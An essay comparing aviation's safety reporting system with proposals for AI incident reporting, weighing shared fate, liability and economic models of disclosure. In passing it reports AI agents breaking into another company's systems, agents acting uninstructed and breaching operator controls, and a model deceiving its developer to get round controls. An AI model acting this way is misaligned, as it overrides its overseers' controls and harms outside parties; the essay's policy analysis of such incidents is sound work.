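# Shared fate and the motive to report: aviation compared with AI development

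## Safety reports in aviation and AI, and what shared fate means

A safety report describes something that went wrong, or nearly did, for people who may be able to stop it happening again. Aviation has relied on such reports for decades. The best-known channel in the United States is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the country's aviation regulator, funds it, and NASA has run it since 1976. Anyone may submit a report, though most come from pilots, cabin crew and others who work in aviation. More than 10,000 arrive in a typical month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

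Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have no settled equivalent of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and several writers have proposed that they copy it. Pilots fly in the aircraft they report on, while the engineers who build a chatbot are seldom among the people it harms. This difference may explain much of why some people report failures and others keep quiet, but it may explain little, because pilots also get something in return for reporting.

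### One pilot's report

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations development official who holds a commercial pilot's licence, described an ordinary case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* in August 2026. He was flying around California, close to Class B airspace, the controlled zone around a busy airport, which a pilot may enter only with a controller's clearance. The controller told him to remain clear, but another radio call overlapped the key words. He thought he had clearance and flew through a corner of the zone. This had no consequences, but he still filed a report with ASRS.

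An ASRS form consists of a narrative and an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, staff stamp the form with the date and time, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics who do not work for the regulator. In 2018 AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, described a staff of 28 in the offices of a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton.

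ASRS has no power to fix hazards itself, but if a report points to one that still exists, its analysts can send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. After one such alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport committed to enlarging a painted X on the pavement and moving it closer to the runway edge so that crews would not mistake the area for a taxiway. An analyst may also call the reporter to clarify a detail. NASA then returns the identification strip to the reporter, removes anything else that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original report.

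Published reports omit more than names. Most reports from private flying describe the aircraft only as high-wing or low-wing instead of giving the exact model, and they usually omit the airport's identifier, according to General Aviation News (2019). AOPA put the share of reports that analysts choose for the online database at about 7 percent, and NASA prints excerpts from a few in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*. A report like Accascina's might therefore never appear in public, but NASA can still count it because it keeps a broad category for every report it receives.

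### The terms of the protection

The current terms are in the FAA's advisory circular AC 00-46F, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which contains two separate promises.

One concerns the report. The FAA undertakes not to ask NASA for it, NASA undertakes not to hand it over, and the FAA may not use it, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. The other concerns the violation. Suppose a controller saw Accascina's aircraft cross the line on radar and told the FAA. The FAA could then act on what the controller saw, and could formally find that he had broken the rules. But it would impose neither a fine nor a suspension of his pilot's certificate, provided that:

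- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it involved no crime, no accident, and no sign that the pilot lacked the qualifications or competence to fly;
- no FAA enforcement action had found him in violation during the previous five years;
- he could prove that he sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is that proof. NASA keeps no copy, so a careful pilot files it somewhere safe.

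Neither promise covers accidents or crimes. Analysts pass reports of either to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, and NASA asks people not to submit them. The waiver of penalties also excludes air traffic controllers covered by a separate scheme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP). ASRS therefore protects pilots only when their errors did not lead to an accident, which makes the model awkward to apply to AI.

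### Incidents, near misses and kinds of report

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or could have. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not, such as Accascina's flight. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a study of reporting in nine safety-critical industries, uses much the same definitions. Most of what there is to learn comes from near misses, which may outnumber harmful events by as much as 300 to one, according to an estimate from medicine that the study cites.

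AI law mostly leaves out near misses. The European Union's AI Act does so, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out, because it defines a "serious incident" by harm that has already happened, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 also covers one kind of event that precedes harm, in which a model deceives its own developer to get round controls and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes broader but voluntary guidance that three US federal agencies issued in October 2026. It has one category for near misses and another for cases where an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) takes significant uninstructed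 actions and breaches its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the firm is harmed.

A mandatory report is one that a law requires, and a voluntary report is one that no law requires. Which reports are mandatory depends on the definitions above, and the results can be surprising. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in 2026, and California officials said the event did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

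Reports also differ in whose failure they describe. The FAA invites people to write to ASRS when they "are involved in, or observe" an unsafe situation, and the risks of reporting differ between the two cases. A pilot who admits to entering the wrong airspace puts his licence at risk, so the waiver is very valuable to him. A pilot who reports a faulty navigation beacon has broken no rule, so she doesn't need the waiver and loses little but time by reporting, unless her employer is responsible for the fault. Then she has reason to worry about her job, and the protection she needs is confidentiality. Many reports describe both kinds of failure, as Accascina's did when it covered his own mistake and a weakness in radio wording that could mislead the next pilot.

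AI has the same split, but the party admitting fault is often a firm. Aviation has separate rules for firms. Airlines and other regulated companies that want to admit a breach use the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), which does not cover those already required by law to report failures and defects. An AI developer disclosing what its model did is more like an airline using that programme than a pilot writing to NASA.

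### Shared fate, financial exposure and two motives

A person has shared fate when the failure that harms the people in their care would physically harm them too. An airline captain shares her passengers' fate almost completely. Financial exposure is the part of a failure's cost that falls on a firm, through lost assets, lost customers, lawsuits, fines or a lower share price. An airline has a lot of financial exposure, but it does not share its passengers' physical risk. It can also insure against much of its loss, whereas insurance on a captain's life would pay only her heirs.

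A pilot's wish to survive does not by itself explain his willingness to report. By the time Accascina wrote to NASA he had landed, and no report could make that flight any safer. Shared fate had given him a reason to avoid the mistake, and afterwards a reason to listen harder to clearances, but he could have done that without telling anyone. A report mainly benefits other pilots. The reporter gets a small share of the future benefit, since he will fly near the same kind of airspace again and hear the same wording. Accascina himself thinks this share matters. He argues that people volunteer what they know only when they believe it will make things safer, "including for themselves". This claim about reporting needs its own evidence, because showing that pilots fly carefully would not establish it.

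A firm that expects to pay for a failure has a financial reason to prevent it, but also a financial reason to stay silent once it has happened. A candid report may record what broke, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer observes that this could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes addressing this reluctance with legal safe harbours, which would shield firms from liability arising from what they report. Heavier liability might therefore lead to safer products but fewer voluntary reports, so anyone who judges how much firms care about safety by counting their reports could mistake a more careful firm for a less careful one.

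### Who could report an AI failure

A pilot who sees a failure in the cockpit often also understands it and could be hurt by it, whereas with AI these three roles tend to fall to different people.

| Possible reporter | What they are placed to see | Can the failure hurt them? | What a report may cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the developer | Logs, test results, known flaws | Seldom, except as a user or in a very wide disaster | Standing at work, possibly the job |
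| Developer, as a firm | Whatever its staff and monitors record | Financially | Evidence for lawsuits, bad publicity |
| Business customer | How the product behaves in its own operations | Its money and data, and in some settings its staff | Admitting its own part in the failure |
| User | The output and what followed from it | Yes, directly | Time and some privacy |
| Outside researcher | Flaws that turn up under probing | Seldom | Perhaps future access to the product |

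People who never used the product can also be hurt, and they may not know that an AI system was involved. Users know that something went wrong, but they rarely know why, and they tend to report problems to the seller. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers who reported a product problem went to the retailer or service provider, and only 10 percent went to a government agency. Their reports are still useful. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, raised 38.3 percent of the incidents.

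The engineer's row needs a qualification. Engineers share everyone's fate in one sense, because some of the harms that worry AI researchers, such as help with biological weapons, would also harm the people who built the model. But this danger is more remote and diluted than a pilot's, and an engineer who stays quiet about one odd test result will almost certainly not be harmed by it.

### The proposals, and the claim to test

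Shrishak, a technology policy researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued in 2023 that AI developers should report near misses through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system guided by aviation's. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national hub for AI incidents, costing $10–25 million a year. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards and does not punish anyone, would have the role that NASA has in aviation reporting, and employees who reported credible threats would be legally protected against retaliation. Dixon and Frase of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, preferred a mixture of mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, arguing that each alone misses too much. GovAI's brief proposed compulsory near-miss reports and a trial of safe harbours to encourage candour.

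The proposal closest to operation comes from industry. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), with ASRS as its example. Members would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days of an incident, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Joining is voluntary, but those who join would be agreeing to report. The draft offers no formal safe harbour.

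SAFE resembles ASRS less closely than its sponsors suggest. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes ASRS as a system for analysing and responding to flight accidents, but the FAA's protection excludes accidents. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the software that logs an AI agent's actions to a flight recorder, but ASRS analysts work from a written account and sometimes a phone call. SAFE would cover cases where an agent has already broken into someone else's system or exposed confidential data. If those are the equivalent of accidents, a pilot in the same position would get neither confidentiality nor a waiver from ASRS. Accascina objects instead that SAFE has no public, non-commercial body to fill NASA's role.

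All these schemes try to reproduce part of what ASRS offers reporters, but none can make AI engineers share the danger of a failure as pilots do. The strongest sceptical claim is that this shared danger is what motivates reporting. On this view, pilots look for hazards, report them and read one another's reports because they will be aboard if the failure happens again. Confidentiality and the waiver only remove an obstacle for people who already want to report. AI developers lack that motive, so the same protections would bring in few reports, mostly of things that outsiders were about to discover anyway. If this is right, people who have the protection without the danger should report markedly less than pilots do.

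There are rival explanations to shared fate. In a comment under Accascina's article, a reader, Justin Philip Flores, suggested that pilots file reports because doing so gives them immunity. Flores added that controllers can see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it, whereas the public learns of an AI failure when the company chooses to disclose it. On that view, pilots report to protect themselves in case they are caught. Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard for its type but doubt that it will transfer to AI. Their reasons include competition between developers and the near-absence of trade unions, but they do not list physical danger to the reporter as a factor.

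Shared fate alone may not be enough to get a reporting system adopted. NASA runs a close-call reporting system for US railways, modeled on its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Train crews ride in the trains, yet only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. The companies decide whether to take part, and they don't face the physical danger that crews do.

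## What a person or a firm weighs before reporting

A pilot may report a hazard because it could kill him, because he wants the waiver, or because he worries about strangers who fly the same route. He may keep quiet to save time or to protect his job. One inequality can hold all of these reasons. A person or firm reports if

r × p × (L_own + w × L_others) + B > C + G

The left side is what reporting is worth to the reporter, and the right side is what it costs.

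- p is the chance that the hazard causes harm if nobody reports it.
- r is the share of that chance that a report removes. If a report cuts the danger by a tenth, r is 0.1.
- L_own is the reporter's own loss if the harm happens, in dollars. For a pilot this is mainly his life, and for a firm it is financial exposure.
- L_others is everyone else's loss, and w is the weight the reporter gives it, from 0 (indifference to strangers) to 1 (a stranger's loss counts as much as his own).
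- B is what the reporter gains even if the report prevents nothing, such as a waiver or a regulator's goodwill.
- C is the cost of reporting: time, embarrassment, risk to a job, evidence for a lawsuit.
- G is the income the reporter loses if someone fixes the fault.

Shared fate affects the decision to report only through L_own. Sceptics of AI reporting are therefore claiming that r × p × L_own is large enough to motivate pilots to report but is far smaller for developers. Flores thinks pilots report for the immunity, and so considers B more important.

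### A pilot, an airline and a developer

All the figures in this example are invented, and only their rough proportions matter.

A pilot, like Accascina, has landed safely after misunderstanding a radio call. Suppose the confusing wording has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing him on some later flight, reporting it would cut that chance by a tenth, and he values his life at $10 million. Shared fate then makes the report worth 0.1 × 1/10,000,000 × $10 million, or $0.10, to him. If reporting also removes a 1% risk of a $20,000 penalty for entering the airspace, that protection is worth $200 to him, 2,000 times as much.

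Firms have larger sums at stake. The developer in the table faces the same hazard as the airline but bears only 2% of the loss, and the rest falls on other people.

| Reporter (invented figures) | p | r | L_own | r × p × L_own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | $10 million | $0.10 |
| Airline | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | $1 billion | $10,000 |
| Developer | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | $20 million | $200 |

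On these numbers, the airline has by far the strongest reason to prevent the harm, even though it is the pilot who could die in a crash. Once he has landed, the pilot has almost no reason to prevent the harm.

### Which conclusions survive other numbers

The waiver remains worth more to the pilot than shared fate if either of two assumptions changes on its own. If he values his life at $1 billion, shared fate is worth $10, compared with $200 for the waiver. If the chance of a penalty is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the waiver is worth $2, which is still 20 times the original ten cents for shared fate.

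Shared fate becomes as strong a motive when the danger falls mainly on the reporter. With r at 0.1, it is worth $200 once p reaches 1 in 5,000. A fault in the aircraft the pilot will fly tomorrow could easily be that dangerous, but he would report it to a mechanic, not to NASA. But suppose a badly lit taxiway at his home airport has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing him, and a report would halve that chance. Shared fate is then worth $50, which may well justify half an hour spent writing the report. The sceptics' argument is strongest for hazards of this kind, which are local, lasting and beyond the pilot's power to fix.

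If the pilot hasn't committed a violation, the waiver gives him no reason to report. If half an hour of his time is worth $25, the ten cents that a report is worth to his own safety won't persuade him to write one, but concern for others might. Suppose 1,000 other crews face the same small danger, each with 100 people on board. At $10 million a life, L_others is $1 trillion, and a report is worth $10,000 × w to him. To cover the $25, he needs to give a stranger's life only a four-hundredth of the weight he gives his own. When a hazard threatens many people, a little concern for them outweighs a lot of concern for oneself. This motive doesn't depend on sharing the danger, so an engineer whose chatbot has millions of users can have it too.

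The 50 to 1 ratio between the two firms comes entirely from the developer's 2% share, so it stays the same under any change in p or r that affects both equally. It changes if one firm's product fails more often than the other's. If the developer's hazard has a 1 in 100 chance of causing harm, its own expected saving is $20,000, twice the airline's.

A large L_own does not guarantee a report either. If a candid account adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit, C is at least $50,000, and even the airline does not report. G can be larger still. If the harmful behaviour brings in an extra $1 million a year, that gain is far larger than either firm's exposure in the table.

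Legal protection lowers C, but it doesn't add to the left side for a reporter who sees little there. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) reviews reporting systems in health, transport and digital security, and warns that voluntary systems may receive too few reports, and incomplete ones, even when they shield reporters from liability. It recommends requiring the core developers to report the most severe events and leaving other reporting voluntary.

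### Repairing a fault without reporting it

The airline's $10,000 is a reason to remove the danger, which a firm can often do without telling anyone. Suppose the airline's mechanics keep misreading a step in its own manual. Once the airline rewrites the step, the danger to its fleet is gone, and L_own is no longer a reason to warn other airlines. In the rule, r should therefore count only what a report adds to a quiet repair, which here is nothing. Likewise, G counts against reporting only if the report would force a repair that the firm could otherwise put off.

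A pilot can't repaint a taxiway or change the words a controller uses, so he has to tell someone if he wants hazards like these removed. An AI developer can retrain a model, filter its output or withdraw it, often without outsiders learning why. A developer with very large financial exposure might therefore become excellent at repairs and still publish nothing. This is a serious problem for explaining reporting by exposure alone, since pilots may seem more willing to report partly because they have no other remedy.

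### What the rule leaves out

Few people calculate the expected value of reporting just after a fright. A pilot who has narrowly missed another aircraft may write a report while still shaken, even though his future danger would count for only pennies in such a calculation. Fear can also stop him from reporting, if a 1% chance of losing his licence feels like 50%. Fear probably shifts reports towards dramatic events and away from dull ones that carry the same risk.

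Habit and professional norms also matter. Someone who has filled in the form 20 times may no longer be making a decision. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) attributes aviation's reporting to a blameless culture, in which people treat the first occurrence of a failure as a chance to learn rather than an occasion for punishment. Where instructors teach that good pilots report, pilots feel uncomfortable staying silent. These influences could be counted in B and C, but a rule that includes enough unobserved feelings would fit any behaviour after the fact and predict none.

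Flying may attract people who tolerate danger, and examiners then turn away the careless ones. Those who remain might report diligently even in a job with no danger. Comparing pilots with software engineers therefore mixes the effect of danger with the effect of who becomes a pilot. It would be better to compare pilots with people who have similar training but work on the ground.

Finally, the rule treats a firm as a single decision-maker, but an engineer may find the flaw, a manager may have a launch date to meet, and a lawyer may review the draft. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers for limiting liability, and firms then bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance. A conscientious engineer with a high w may have no say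 in what the firm reports.

### Lessons that others can use for free

Even a firm that doesn't fear lawsuits has a reason to report too little. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a failure holds a lesson worth $5,000 to each of 20 firms, and that investigating the failure and writing it up costs $20,000. The lesson is worth $100,000 in all, but no single firm gains enough to cover the $20,000. Economists call such a lesson a public good because one firm's use of it leaves just as much for the others, and the firm that produced it cannot easily make them pay.

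McGregor began work in 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, after seeing companies repeat one another's mistakes. He expected firms and governments to collect and share their own records, but after eight years they have not done so in the way he hoped. He mostly blames the fear of creating evidence for lawsuits, so the case does not isolate the effect of the public-good problem, though both discourage reporting. He notes that many firms do collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without being labelled as records of harm.

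*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that safety research has the same weakness, since much of it is expensive at the outset and competitors can then copy the result. The usual remedy is public money. The FAA funds ASRS, for example, and the pilot contributes only his time.

Unlike a public good, which gives others a benefit that the reporter can't charge for, an externality is a harm that an activity does to people who have no say in it and are not compensated. In the rule, it is the part of L_others to which a firm gives no weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of its examples is a system that someone uses to make non-consensual intimate images, where the victim may never have dealt with the company.

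A firm's incentives depend a good deal on whether the victim is a customer. Trout argues that competition already pushes developers to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact, because unreliable products sell badly. Competition creates no such pressure to prevent rare catastrophes, because a firm that spends heavily on prevention has little to show its customers, and a competitor that spends nothing may look just as safe for years.

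### Firms too poor to pay for the harm

L_own is also capped, because nobody can lose more than they have. Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company itself can lose at most $100 million. Such parties take up risky activities too readily, and they may take too little care in carrying them out.

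How much care an injurer takes when its assets are less than the harm it could cause depends on the liability rule. Shavell found that under strict liability, where injurers pay however careful they were, those with very few assets take no care, and care then rises with assets. Under a negligence rule, where only careless injurers pay, an injurer will take full care even with assets somewhat below the harm, because proper care frees it from liability.

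Insurance does not solve the problem by itself. If the person with $30,000 buys full cover, seven-tenths of his premium pays for the $70,000 he could never have been made to pay, so he may sensibly decline. The state can force him to insure, but this improves his care only if the insurer can observe it. Shavell's electricity company, once insured, might skimp on training its plant operators if the insurer couldn't tell. Shavell (2005) also notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that minimum asset requirements may shut out some firms whose activity would be worthwhile.

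Shavell was writing about care, not reports, but the ceiling also affects the motive to report. A developer with $5 billion in assets gains as much from preventing a $5 billion disaster as from preventing a $500 billion one, so it has no stronger financial reason to report the worst hazards.

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the argument to AI legal services, many of which come from young companies with limited funds. Among the firms that build the most advanced models, Trout thought, based on their finances in mid-2025, that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could plainly survive a sudden $20 billion liability, but that many of the start-ups plausibly could not.

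Trout nevertheless concluded, to his surprise, that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. Shavell's model counts only present assets, and leaves out future profits and everything people want besides money. Trout expects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and thinks the race for market share matters more. This is only an intuition, but the point about future profits seems right. A start-up with few assets and a huge valuation has much more to lose than its bank balance. That raises L_own, and it also raises C, because a candid report can frighten investors, just as an accident can.

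### Why silent firms can stay silent

Customers could perhaps solve the problem by distrusting any firm that says nothing, as buyers do in a well-known 1981 model by the economist Sanford Grossman. Every seller in the model knows the quality of its own product, and buyers assume that a silent seller has something to hide. The best of the silent sellers therefore gains by revealing its quality. Buyers then think worse of the sellers that remain silent, so the next best reveals its quality too, and this continues until all of them have.

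Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed why this unravelling can stop. In their model, a firm must pay to learn how harmful its product is, and buyers cannot tell whether a silent firm has bad news or no news. A firm with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that never investigated.

An example with invented figures shows how much harm a firm can hide by staying silent when some firms haven't tested their products. Suppose products cause anywhere from $0 to $100 of expected harm, with all values equally likely, and half of the firms have tested theirs. Under Polinsky and Shavell's equilibrium condition, buyers will assume that a silent firm's product causes about $59 of harm. Firms that know their figure is lower will publish it. A firm that knows its product causes $90 of harm will stay silent, and buyers will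 assume the $59 figure. If nine in ten firms have tested, the assumed figure rises to about $76. Firms can hide some harm this way unless all of them have tested.

A legal duty to disclose changes what firms choose to learn. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm can advertise a good test result and hide a bad one. A duty to disclose forces it to publish both, so the test is worth less to it and fewer firms will pay for one. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either system can leave society better off, depending on the costs and on what buyers want.

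This warning applies to AI proposals such as GovAI's for compulsory near-miss reports, because a developer that has to report every near miss in its logs has a reason to log less. But the argument for leaving disclosure voluntary is weaker than it appears, because a reporting system exists to collect bad news. In the model, firms test more when disclosure is voluntary, but they still hide bad results, so the extra testing brings the public only more good news. It may be better to require firms to look for problems as well as report them. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this would work if regulators knew enough to specify the tests. Regulators often don't know enough. US rules, for example, made manufacturers test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

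The model also assumes that the people who get hurt are the buyers. If the victims are strangers, buyers have less reason to care what a firm is hiding, so the firm loses few sales by staying silent.

Liability can encourage or discourage reporting, depending on whether the firm would have to pay even if it stayed silent. Polinsky and Shavell find that a firm that must pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it was, may want to publish even bad news, because warned customers take precautions and the firm saves money. Their model assumes that the firm pays whether or not it discloses anything. In a real court, the victim must first show what happened, and the firm's own report may be the best proof available. That gives the firm a reason to keep quiet, which is the usual complaint about liability.

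Friehe and Schulte, in *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, find that a firm that is not fully liable may also have too little incentive to learn how risky its product is, although in some cases a firm may put too much effort into finding out.

### Warnings that help a rival

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, every firm sells a different product, so buyers learn nothing about one firm's product from another firm's disclosure. But AI developers build similar products and watch one another closely. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that finds solid evidence of a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning lets outsiders defend themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead. A rival may respond by speeding up its research, which makes an accident more likely.

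The laboratory in Ding's model weighs much the same things as the reporter in the rule. Its benefit from warning is the reduction in the chance of an accident multiplied by its own loss from one, plus any outside reward. It weighs this against the cost of preparing the warning and the damage from a faster rival. That damage is greatest for a laboratory with a valuable lead, so the most advanced laboratories stay silent more often.

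Large rewards for reporting can make an accident more likely. Ding gives a numerical example in arbitrary units. Among laboratories with evidence of a hazard, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others warn when the total return from warning is 4. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, and the chance of an accident falls by 0.024 percentage points. When a larger reward raises the return to 7, the shares that warn rise to 33% and 50%. But the rival speeds up after every warning, and the chance of an accident is 0.077 percentage points higher than if nobody could warn.

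In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk when there is no outside reward, because a laboratory that would suffer from the accident and gains nothing else by speaking will not issue a warning that does more harm than good. This is a kind of argument for shared fate, or at least for financial exposure, but it concerns the quality of reports, not their number. In the same example, the laboratory's own stake gives a return of only 0.75. By Ding's formulas, about 3% of advanced laboratories and 5% of the others would speak up at that return, and a moderate reward improves on that.

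A confidential channel helps more. When Ding adds one to the example with a return of 4, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. Accident risk falls by 0.159 points, more than six times the reduction without the channel, even though confidential reports protect people less than public ones do. For an AI developer, confidentiality therefore has to include secrecy from competitors, which is harder to arrange if they sit on the body that receives the reports.

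## Why pilots report, and what they keep quiet about

Shared fate alone has not been enough to make pilots report freely. They were slow to admit mistakes to the authorities before NASA became involved and they were offered protection, and surveys since then have found that they still keep a lot from their airlines and their doctors.

### The warning before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 was flying to Washington with 92 people on board. High crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington National, so the crew diverted to Dulles. They were 44 miles out, at 7,000 feet and in bad weather, when the controller cleared them for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much nearer the airport. He noticed that his chart gave 3,400 feet for one stretch of the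 route, discussed it with his crew, and decided the clearance allowed the lower figure. The aircraft hit a Virginia mountainside at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people.

Six weeks earlier another crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA recalled in 1996 that they flew for United Airlines. They landed without trouble and realised how low they had been only when they went back over the chart.

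*CFIT, Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, N54328, Berryville, Virginia* (1974), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, describes what happened to their warning. The crew submitted it through a programme the airline had started that January, which let pilots report without giving their names. The airline had promised not to punish them for what they disclosed. After speaking to the FAA's staff in the Dulles tower, the airline believed that controllers would in future give the clearance about 30 miles out and usually watch the aircraft on radar, and it decided it didn't need to recommend anything to the FAA. It sent its own crews a notice reminding them that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own, but pilots at other airlines got no such notice.

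Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, gives a less favorable account of the FAA's part. In AOPA's *Secret is safe*, she says that United did tell the FAA its crews found the wording confusing, and that the FAA replied that it didn't know what to do with the information. Whichever account is right, the NTSB found that the US Air Force and TWA, the airline that lost the aircraft, had both already told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase.

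United's crew reported a mistake that nobody else seems to have noticed, as one would hope of people who share their passengers' danger. But pilots had always shared that danger, and witnesses told the investigators that people didn't report unsafe conditions to the FAA or the airlines because they feared punishment. United's crew reported their mistake after the airline had removed some of that fear. The airline itself behaved like the firm that fixes its own manual and then has little reason to warn others.

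About half an hour before the crash, another captain received a similar clearance, was unsure how low he could safely fly, and asked the controller. The controller told him, and he landed safely. Shared fate gave him a reason to ask, but without a report his caution protected only his own aircraft. The FAA had no formal system through which he could have told others about the problem.

### The scheme that pilots did not trust

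The FAA opened its own reporting programme in May 1975. It promised pilots and controllers immunity from discipline if they reported in time, except after accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Earlier schemes, one dating from 1968, had offered immunity to people who reported near collisions in the air. According to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), the new programme was the first to cover other hazards as well.

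The FAA's own reporting program had received no reports after six months, Connell told AOPA. The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, had objected to the FAA receiving the reports. William Reynard, an earlier director of ASRS, describes the same difficulty more mildly in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, writing that people in aviation had "misgivings" about giving sensitive information to an agency that could punish them, even though the agency had promised not to use the information. So the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to collect the reports.

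NASA's version opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in three months. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) recorded in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* that more than 99% of the usable reports carried the reporter's name. Flying had not become more dangerous since 1975, and the FAA had offered to waive penalties both times. The main change was that NASA, rather than the FAA, now received the reports. This counts against the view that shared fate produces reports by itself, and against Flores's view that immunity does, because pilots had both in 1975 and still sent nothing.

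The comparison is imperfect. Connell gave the figure of zero more than 40 years later. The FAA and NASA signed their agreement in August 1975, only three months after the first programme began, so some pilots may have been waiting for the new one. NASA also promoted its system. But these factors seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between zero and 1,464.

It is unclear how much the waiver mattered once pilots trusted the recipient. During those three months the FAA asked NASA 169 times whether it held a report on an event, so that the FAA could waive the penalty, and NASA had one in only 16 cases. About 1% of the usable reports matched an event that the FAA had asked about. But a pilot can't know in advance whether anyone noticed his mistake, so many of the others may have filed in case they needed the waiver. AOPA calls it a myth that most people file for the immunity, and points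 out that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with breaking a rule. That is good evidence that immunity is not the only motive, though it might be one in the other 58%.

Reynard thought pilots reported both to protect themselves and to make the system safer, and he warned that most would stop if they saw no results. He considered the promise not to use reports against people essential, but he could imagine a system succeeding without the waiver. He also noticed that people in aviation had usually been willing to talk about accidents, equipment and other people's actions, but were more reluctant to disclose their own errors. Reporting schemes dating back to the early 1940s had disappointed mainly for that reason. By contrast, more than 70% of the roughly 297,000 reports that ASRS received in its first 19 years included human errors.

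### Incidents that pilots did not report

No one can tell from a large number of reports how many incidents went unreported. Haslbeck, Schmidt-Moll and Schubert (2015), in *Pilots’ Willingness to Report Aviation Incidents*, tried to measure underreporting at one airline. Of 120 pilots who had come in for a compulsory simulator experiment, 86 filled in an anonymous questionnaire while they waited. For each of 35 kinds of event, they gave the number they had experienced in the past year and the number they had reported. The table below leaves out events that the crew had fully under control, because pilots' counts of these varied widely. One pilot might count 1,000 small departures from procedure in a year, and another none.

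| Event | Number experienced | Share not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong take-off data or performance calculation | 25 | 100% |
| Departure from standard procedures | 140 | 97% |
| Unstable approach, continued anyway | 32 | 97% |
| Fatigue, illness or stress | 338 | 96% |
| Near miss on the ground | 9 | 33% |
| Loss of safe distance from another aircraft | 12 | 25% |
| Hard landing | 4 | 0% |

The numbers in the lower rows are tiny, and all of them depend on memory. Even so, the danger to pilots does not reliably predict what they reported. Fatigue, illness and stress were among the five kinds of event that pilots most often described as completely out of control, yet pilots reported only about one in 25 of these cases.

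What pilots report may depend more on whether someone else would find out. Controllers can see on radar that two aircraft have come too close, and a hard landing shows up in the aircraft's recorded data, but nobody else has to know that a pilot was exhausted. This would support Flores's suspicion that pilots report what they might be caught doing. But the unstable approaches don't fit, because flight recorders capture those too and pilots reported almost none of them. Pilots may also report hard landings more readily than tiredness because a hard landing is an obvious event with an obvious form to fill in, while tiredness has no clear threshold.

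The pilots' own reasons for not reporting were more mundane. Short-haul pilots complained first about slow, complicated reporting software, then about negative reactions from their superiors, and then that reports changed nothing. Long-haul pilots put their superiors' reactions first. Nearly half of all pilots said they wrote fewer reports than they had ten years earlier, and 3% said they wrote more.

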